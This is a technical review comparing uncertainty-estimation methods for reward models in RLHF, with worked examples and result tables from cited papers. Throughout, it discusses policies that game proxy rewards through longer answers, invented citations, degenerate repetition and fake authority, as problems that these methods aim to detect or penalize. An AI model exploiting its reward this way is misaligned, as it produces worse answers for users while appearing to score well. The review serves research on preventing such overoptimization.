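Pessimism may discourage good but unusual answers. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) acknowledge this risk for their own method in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*. In their summarization runs, policies trained on the mean reward of five ensemble members overoptimized, but subtracting a multiple of the members' standard deviation eliminated the problem across four random seeds.

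### Cost and failures compared with a variance head

An ensemble of five reward models with 8 billion parameters each has 40 billion weights, whereas a variance head adds a few thousand to a single model. A pretraining ensemble takes far more compute to train, because each member needs its own pretraining run.

Zhai and colleagues use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) to train fewer weights. LoRA freezes the pretrained weights and trains small matrices added to them. Across all five members of their ensemble, the trained weights totaled only 1.25% of the number in a 7-billion-parameter model. Scoring an answer still takes five passes, because each member changes the calculation inside the network.

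The members of an ordinary LoRA ensemble were too similar. Their disagreement rose early in policy training and then barely distinguished good answers from overoptimized ones. Zhai and colleagues added a loss term that pushes the members' matrices apart. With this term, disagreement grew more steadily as optimization continued. However, members with different weights can still make the same errors, such as rewarding length.

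| | Variance head | Ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|
| Passes to score an answer | One | Usually five |
| Effect on the mean reward | Joint training can make it less accurate | Averaging usually makes it more accurate |
| Familiar answer that splits judges | Large penalty | Small penalty if data are plentiful |
| Unfamiliar answer | Depends on how the head generalizes | Penalized if the members generalize differently |
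| Flaw that all members would share | Likely to miss it | Misses it |

The ensemble's clearest advantage is that it can improve the mean even if its members' disagreement is useless. A fair comparison should therefore give both methods the same mean and change only the penalty. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) tests another alternative, which penalizes answers whose internal representations a second network predicts badly. This penalty raised best-of-512 accuracy on school mathematics from 71.5% to 81.1%.

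### Ensembles of variance heads

A developer can also give every member a variance head, as Lou and colleagues did with three URMs. If member j predicts a mean μⱼ and a variance σⱼ², the total variance of the combined prediction is

average of the σⱼ² + variance of the μⱼ

The average variance mostly reflects disagreement among judges, and the variance of the means reflects disagreement among members. The next table gives invented values for five members.

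| Answer | Members' means | Average predicted variance | Variance of the means | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, judges split | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Strange, members disagree | 1, 3, 4, 5, 7 | 0.1 | 4 | 4.1 |
| Strange, all members overrate it | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

A penalty on the total variance treats the first two answers almost alike. Keeping the parts separate lets a developer choose one coefficient for contested answers and another for epistemic uncertainty, which isn't possible with a single variance head, but neither part flags the third answer.

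The separation is also imperfect in practice, because each member's predicted variance still includes some of that member's misfit. Variance collapse can affect every member at once.

Training on votes creates another problem because the Thurstone likelihood does not fix the scale of each member's rewards. Suppose two members differ only in that one's scale is twice as large. They give one answer mean rewards of 3 and 6, and a better answer 4 and 8. The variance between the members' means is 2.25 for the first answer and 4 for the better one, so the better answer gets the larger penalty even though both members rank the answers identically. Before comparing members, a developer can apply the earlier remedy to each one separately by dividing its rewards by their spread on a fixed set of answers.

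## Bayesian and distance-based uncertainty compared

Training several reward models and comparing them, as an ensemble does, shows how far the training data determine a reward. Bayesian methods start from one trained model and calculate which other weights would have fitted the data almost as well. Distance-based methods measure how far an answer lies from known answers. Bayesian and distance-based methods often lead to nearly the same formula.

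### The Bayesian linear head

The simplest version treats only the reward head as uncertain. *RewardUQ* (Yang, Stante and colleagues, 2026), which compares uncertainty methods for reward models, describes this version for comparison data. The reward is θ·z, where θ denotes the reward head's weights and z denotes the network's last internal representation of an answer (called h earlier).

1. Freeze the rest of the network and choose a prior, which says what the weights might be before any data arrive. Here each weight is normal with mean 0 and variance 1/τ.
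2. Find the most probable weights given the prior and the votes. This is Bradley-Terry training with an added penalty on large weights.
3. Measure how sharply the fit worsens as the weights move away from that optimum. The matrix of second derivatives is

H = τI + Σ P(1 − P)(z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ

where the sum runs over the training pairs, z⁺ and z⁻ represent the chosen and rejected answers, and P is the predicted probability of the recorded vote.

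4. Replace the true distribution of plausible weights with a normal distribution that has the same peak and the same curvature there. This is the Laplace approximation, and its covariance matrix is H⁻¹. The reward of an answer then has standard deviation

u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z)

Suppose the representation has two entries and H is diagonal with values 100 and 1. An answer at z = (1, 0) has u = √(1/100) = 0.1, and an answer at z = (0, 1) has u = 1. With τ = 1, H would have these values after 396 comparisons between evenly matched answers that differ only in the first entry, by one unit, since 1 + 396 × 0.25 = 100. Another 1,200 such comparisons would halve the first uncertainty to 0.05 and leave the second at 1.

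No formula ties a variance head's output to data coverage in this way. In the earlier example, where an entry was 0 for every training answer and 5 for a new style, a random starting weight decided whether the variance head's output rose or fell. The Bayesian head, with τ = 1, adds 25 to the variance regardless of the starting weights. It also treats disagreement differently, because pairs on which the judges disagree have P near ½, where P(1 − P) is largest. These pairs therefore add more to H and reduce the uncertainty faster than pairs on which the judges mostly agree.

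The size of the penalty on unfamiliar answers depends on τ, which the developer chooses. In a direction along which the data never varied, the variance is the squared distance divided by τ. *RewardUQ* searched over values of τ from 0.001 to 0.1, and this variance is 100 times larger at the lowest value than at the highest. Familiar pairs provide little evidence about which value is right.

Votes cause a second difficulty. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that uncertainty about a single answer's reward is poorly defined, because adding the same amount to all the rewards for one prompt changes no vote. A prior still gives the Bayesian head a definite variance, but that variance includes uncertainty about the arbitrary amount. Suppose features shared by all answers to a prompt contribute 9 to each variance. The answers in the example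 then have standard deviations of 3.00 and 3.16 instead of 0.1 and 1, so a penalty on the standard deviation hardly separates them, though a penalty on the variance still does. Another solution is to apply the formula to the difference between two answers' representations, which cancels whatever they share.

The method takes little compute. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) adds it to an already trained reward model whose head has about 512 weights, and uses the uncertainty to choose which comparisons people should label next.

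### Laplace approximations over LoRA adapters

The frozen network may itself have learned the wrong features, and a Bayesian last layer ignores that possibility. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, extend the calculation to the weights that LoRA trains throughout the network. They train a reward model as usual and then fit a normal distribution around the trained LoRA weights. The reward's variance is

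Λ = gᵀΣg

where Σ is the covariance of the weights and g lists how much the reward would change per unit change in each weight. For a linear head g is just z, which gives the earlier formula. The mean reward stays exactly as it was, so the method can't make it less accurate, but computing g for every answer costs more than a single forward pass.

The experiment used a proxy reward model of 70 million parameters, a policy of 1.4 billion and a gold reward model of 7 billion. Yang and colleagues sampled 12,500 answers for each of 1,000 prompts. Without a penalty, the gold score of the selected answer eventually fell as N grew. Subtracting a multiple of the variance Λ or of its square root from the proxy score improved the gold score considerably, and the variance may have worked slightly better than its square root at lower optimization pressure. The gap between the penalized and unpenalized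 proxy scores widened as N grew, as expected if more unusual answers get larger variances.

An ordinary ensemble also did much better than the single model, and an ensemble whose members each had a Laplace variance did better still. The combined variance of that second ensemble is the sum of its members' variances divided by the square of their number, which assumes independent errors. For five members with variance 1, this formula gives 0.2, whereas the earlier example with correlated errors gave 0.68. The formula also leaves out the disagreement between the members' means.

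This is good evidence for best-of-N with a very small reward model. The paper's conclusion extends the benefit to reinforcement learning, but its results section covers only best-of-N. The paper does include an answer from an overoptimized policy that degenerates into repeating "quality and quality", which the proxy scored 7.1 and the gold model −0.9. A measure of unfamiliarity should easily flag text that odd. Later work has taken the Bayesian approach in other directions. For instance, *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) infers a distribution over rewards from a few demonstrations supplied when the model is used.

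### Adversarial policy optimization

In *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) tested a last-layer estimate in reinforcement learning. Their uncertainty for an answer is b√(zᵀM⁻¹z), where M is a multiple of the identity matrix plus the sum of zzᵀ over all the training answers. They prove that, up to a constant, this bounds the reward model's error with high probability if the network is infinitely wide and meets a further technical condition.

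M adds up the answers, while H adds up the differences within pairs, so a feature with the same value in both answers increases M but not H. Suppose all 2,000 answers in 1,000 training pairs open with the same greeting, recorded as a 1 in some entry of z. If M and H both start at 1 in that direction, M rises to 2,001, and an answer that greets the user twice has an uncertainty of 2/√2001, or about 0.04 (with b = 1). H stays at 1, which gives an uncertainty of 2. The larger uncertainty is correct, because the votes provide no evidence about whether the greeting is worth anything. The proof's confidence region can't come from votes alone in such a direction, since changing the weight there doesn't change the probability of any vote.

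Their training method, AdvPO, trains the policy to do well under the least favourable reward weights within a confidence region of size b, rather than subtracting this uncertainty from each answer's reward. The same weights must apply to every answer, so the method is less pessimistic than penalizing answers separately. Suppose the policy produces answers at z = (0, 1) and z = (0, −1) equally often, M is diagonal with values 100 and 1, and b = 1. Separate penalties subtract 1 from each reward. AdvPO's penalty is 0, because any weights that lower one answer's reward raise the other's by the same amount. This cancellation could also hide two exploits that lie in opposite directions.

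AdvPO also subtracts the reward of reference answers, such as ones that people preferred. If g is the policy's average representation minus that of the reference answers, the total penalty is b√(gᵀM⁻¹g). The policy is therefore not penalized for moving towards the reference answers, even if they are unusual.

Zhang and colleagues measured whether uncertainty rises with the gap between proxy and gold rewards, which the variance-head experiments had not done. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with PPO against a proxy of the same size, turned off the KL penalty to provoke overoptimization, and logged answers every 10 steps. Their uncertainty estimate rose as the gap grew. The disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter reward models tracked the gap less closely, especially for summaries of Reddit posts. A Gaussian process built on 2,000 training answers did about as well on dialogues,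 but on summaries its uncertainty rose steeply between steps 100 and 500, while the proxy and gold rewards still agreed.

This is encouraging, but both the gap and the uncertainty tend to grow during training, so a correlation across the run doesn't show that, among the best answers to one prompt, the more uncertain ones are more overrated.

They then trained reward models on human preferences and compared the resulting policies. GPT-4 judged each pair of answers in both orders, and three people decided the cases where it was inconsistent or called a tie. The table gives the percentages of wins and losses for the first method in each row.

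| Comparison | Dialogues, 200 prompts | Summaries, 100 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on each answer vs. ordinary PPO | 33.5 to 27.0 | 50 to 30 |
| AdvPO vs. ordinary PPO | 31.0 to 20.0 | 75 to 18 |
| AdvPO vs. PPO with reference answers | 35.5 to 25.0 | 55 to 39 |
| AdvPO vs. penalty on each answer | 36.0 to 24.5 | 67 to 30 |

The third row is the fairest test of the uncertainty, since both methods use reference answers. AdvPO's lead on summaries shrinks from 57 points to 16 there, so the reference answers seem to explain much of its success. If the two methods were equally good, a gap at least as large as the third row's would appear about 7% of the time for dialogues and 12% for summaries. Together these results favour AdvPO, but not overwhelmingly.

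The penalty on each answer also beat an ensemble penalty based on three 3-billion-parameter models, by 39.5% to 31.0% on dialogues and 64% to 26% on summaries. The two methods used roughly the same total number of weights, so the single larger model may simply have had a better mean reward.

Two choices in the experiment weaken the link to the theory. Zhang and colleagues tuned b² by hand over four values, because the right confidence level is hard to know in advance. They picked the final PPO policy by its reward on validation prompts, but for AdvPO they also required that uncertainty had stopped rising. PPO might have done better with the same stopping rule.

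### Sending uncertain pairs to a stronger judge

A developer can also use uncertainty to decide when to get a second opinion. Xu and colleagues train a model that reads both answers to a prompt and predicts the difference in their rewards. This avoids a problem with separate rewards, which votes determine only up to an arbitrary added amount. Their model uses a spectral-normalized Gaussian process. Spectral normalization limits how much certain layers can stretch their inputs, which is meant to keep distances between representations meaningful. The last layer passes the representation through a fixed set of random cosine functions and applies a Bayesian linear head to the results.

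If φ is the vector of cosine outputs and Σ the covariance of the head's weights, the uncertainty is

u = √(1 + λφᵀΣφ)

where λ is a scaling factor. The model divides its predicted difference by u. A predicted difference of 2 with u = 1.4 becomes 1.43, which lowers the predicted chance of winning from 88% to 81% but never changes the predicted winner. Because cosines stay between −1 and 1, u has an upper limit, however strange the pair. That is enough for deciding which pairs to check, but a penalty based on u would be too small for extreme errors.

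Xu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 6,766 pairs and sent the pairs with the highest u to DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons at length before judging. The RM-Bench benchmark tests whether a model can judge pairs of answers correctly despite differences in style.

| Pairs sent to DeepSeek-R1 | RewardBench accuracy | RM-Bench accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 68.0% |
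| About 10%, chosen at random | 87.5% | 70.0% |
| About 10%, most uncertain | 89.2% | 71.6% |
| About 43%, chosen at random | 89.1% | 77.1% |
| About 43%, most uncertain | 91.6% | 81.9% |
| All | 92.3% | 88.1% |

The uncertainty carries some information, since choosing pairs for the judge by uncertainty beats choosing them at random. But it correlates only weakly with accuracy, at −0.21 and −0.23 on the two benchmarks, according to Xu and colleagues' conference poster. The judge also took longer on uncertain pairs. On RewardBench, routing 42.5% of pairs by uncertainty took 609 seconds, compared with 541 for the same number of random pairs and 1,113 for all of them.

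The gains in policy training were small. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, the win rate was 28.1% without the judge, 29.8% when it handled the most uncertain 18.3% of pairs, and 28.5% when it handled a similar number of random pairs. Sending the judge a random 6.4% of pairs gave 26.5%, lower than not using it. Using a better judge on a few random pairs shouldn't lower the win rate, so differences of a point or two may be mostly noise between runs.

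### Pessimistic best-of-N

Yu and colleagues use prediction error to measure how unfamiliar an answer is. They train a small second network to predict the internal representation at some layer of a frozen reward model, using answers that the policy writes to ordinary training prompts. The second network should predict this representation well for typical answers and badly for strange ones. For each candidate in best-of-N, they subtract a multiple of the squared prediction error from the reward. Training the second network requires prompts but no human judgments.

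They sampled up to 512 answers from a 3-billion-parameter policy and trained the predictor only on prompts from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. MATH-500 contains harder mathematics, and BigBench-Hard covers other kinds of reasoning. The table shows accuracy at N = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward minus penalty | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
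| Penalty alone | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

On GSM8K the penalty prevented most of the decline, and combining it with the reward also beat the reward model's best accuracy at any N, 79.3%. But ignoring the reward and choosing the most typical answer did nearly as well there and better on the other two datasets. This suggests that the reward model was poor at these tasks and that the penalty helped mainly by favouring normal-looking answers. In one of the paper's examples that supports this, the reward model's top choice among 1,000 answers was long, wrong and in the wrong format, and the penalty moved it to 996th place. For another problem, the penalty raised a short, correct and properly formatted answer from 976th place to first.

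The predictor must not be too good, or it will also predict strange answers well. For this reason, larger predictors roughly halved the prediction error but lowered final accuracy from 81.3–82.2% to 78.4–80.2%. Accuracy also depended on the target, reaching at most 74.9% at N = 512 when the predictor was trained on the features of a random network instead of the reward model's.

Miao and colleagues derive a related penalty for reinforcement learning. It has the same form as the last-layer formula, but its matrix is the covariance of the starting policy's representations, so it measures how far an answer is from that policy's typical answers. It can therefore flag an unusual answer even if the reward model has a good basis for scoring it.

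### The RewardUQ comparison

Most of these papers test one method, each in its own setting. *RewardUQ* compares four methods under common conditions: 20 small reward heads on a frozen network, eight LoRA adapters, the Bayesian linear head, and dropout. The dropout method trains a policy by DPO, computes rewards from that policy's probabilities, and measures how much the rewards vary when it switches off random parts of the last representation.

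Each method gives an interval around an answer's reward, and a prediction counts as confident if the two answers' intervals don't overlap. The main score rewards confident correct predictions and penalizes confident wrong ones:

score = CT / (T + 0.2F) − CF / (F + 0.2T)

T and F are the numbers of correct and wrong predictions, and CT and CF are the numbers of confident correct and confident wrong predictions. If a model gets 80 of 100 pairs right, 50 of them confidently, and 5 of its 20 mistakes are confident, it scores 50/84 − 5/36, or about 0.46. The comparison also measures calibration, including the average distance by which the observed frequency of a preference falls outside the predicted bounds. A model could pass that check easily by predicting very wide intervals, so the main score gives credit for confidence.

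The models had 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and were trained on three preference datasets, with RewardBench as the final test. The starting network and its size mattered more than the uncertainty method. The two methods that freeze the network did much better when it had already been trained as a reward model on about 26 million pairs. When they started from a general language model, they did worse than the LoRA ensemble and dropout, which adjust the network. The Bayesian head scored highest in most settings but scored below the ensemble of small heads on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 62,000 pairs. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence.

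It makes sense that the starting network matters, because the Bayesian formula can only measure coverage of features that the network represents. A developer choosing between these methods should probably put more effort into the starting network than into the formula on top of it.

*RewardUQ* leaves out reward models that predict a mean and a variance, so its results don't show whether a Bayesian head beats a variance head. It also deliberately omits policy training, to keep the quality of the estimates separate from the complications of reinforcement learning. The test answers were therefore not selected for high scores, and a method could rank first on them and still fail on answers an optimizer has found.

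### When an exploit looks familiar

All these methods assign low uncertainty to an exploit whose features resemble those of good training answers. If answers with invented citations share the representation of well-sourced ones, the last-layer formulas give both the same u. The theory behind pessimistic best-of-N avoids this problem by assuming that the reward model is exactly right within a familiar set of directions and errs only outside them. If the error outside them varies as much as the true reward, ordinary best-of-N achieves about 71% of the best possible quality, while the penalized version approaches 100% as N grows. An error inside the familiar directions would get no penalty.

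A related problem can arise even when the representation changes. In the earlier example with summaries, every ensemble member predicted that the reward would keep rising with length, and the Bayesian head does the same. If the first entry of z measures length, H is 100 in that direction and the learned weight is 1, an answer at z = (10, 0) has a predicted reward of 10 and a standard deviation of only 1. If judges stop liking longer answers at some point, the head makes a common-mode error, shared by all the weights that are plausible under its posterior.

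The best reply comes from Zhang and colleagues, who argue that pretraining gives language models rich, general features, and that the reward head is less reliable because it depends on limited preference data. If so, many exploits will differ from good answers in some direction that the comparisons did not cover, and H will show it. This is an advantage over a variance head, which can be insensitive to such a direction. But the advantage applies only to exploits that the features distinguish, and earlier evidence on feature overlap in reward models was mixed.

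An uncertainty estimate can also use earlier layers, as in Laplace-LoRA and pessimistic best-of-N, because they may still encode a difference that the last layer has discarded. Spectral normalization is likewise meant to keep such differences from being lost. None of these methods helps if the network never encoded whether a citation exists.

Outside evidence can help when an exploit looks familiar to the reward model, but only if it covers the answers that contain the exploit. A router sends the stronger judge only pairs that look uncertain, so the judge never checks these answers. Also sending it a small random sample of confident pairs would catch common exploits, and adding its verdicts to the training data could then correct the reward itself.

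*HARVE* (2026) addresses the problem directly with 1,203 pairs of good and exploiting answers. Each exploiting answer keeps the length, structure and tone of the good one but adds a single flaw, such as a fake authority or a missing reasoning step. The method finds training pairs on which a reward model prefers the exploit, estimates the directions in the representation associated with those mistakes, and removes those directions from the reward head. If the head's weights are (0.6, 0.8) and the exploits lie along (0, 1), the edited weights are (0.6, 0), and moving in that direction no longer changes the reward. The method needs no uncertainty estimate, but it works only for kinds of exploit that the developer has already collected. The same pairs would be a demanding test for the methods in this section, since a useful uncertainty estimate should be higher for the exploiting answer in each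 pair.

The following table compares the methods with variance heads and ensembles.

| Method | What it estimates | Cost of scoring | Unfamiliar answers | Evidence under optimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance head | Spread of the labels, mixed with the model's own misfit | One pass | Variance may rise or fall | Helped in best-of-64 with anchor labels; unclear in policy training |
| Ensemble | Disagreement among trained models | Usually one pass per member | Rises if members generalize differently | Less overoptimization in best-of-N and policy training, but shared errors remain |
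| Bayesian linear head | Uncertainty in the last layer's weights | One pass and a matrix product | Rises in directions the comparisons rarely varied | None in *RewardUQ*, which used fixed pairs |
| Laplace-LoRA | Uncertainty in the adapter weights | One pass and a gradient | Rises if the reward depends on poorly determined weights | Helped in best-of-12,500 with a very small reward model |
| AdvPO | Worst case over last-layer weights for the whole policy | One pass and a matrix product | Rises as the policy's average moves away from the reference answers | Beat PPO on two datasets, partly because of reference answers |
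| Gaussian process with routing | Distance from the training pairs | One pass per pair, plus calls to the judge | Rises up to a limit | Small gains in policy training |
| Pessimistic best-of-N | Error in predicting the reward model's features | One pass and a small second network | Rises unless the predictor generalizes too well | Prevented most of the decline in best-of-512 on GSM8K; no policy training |
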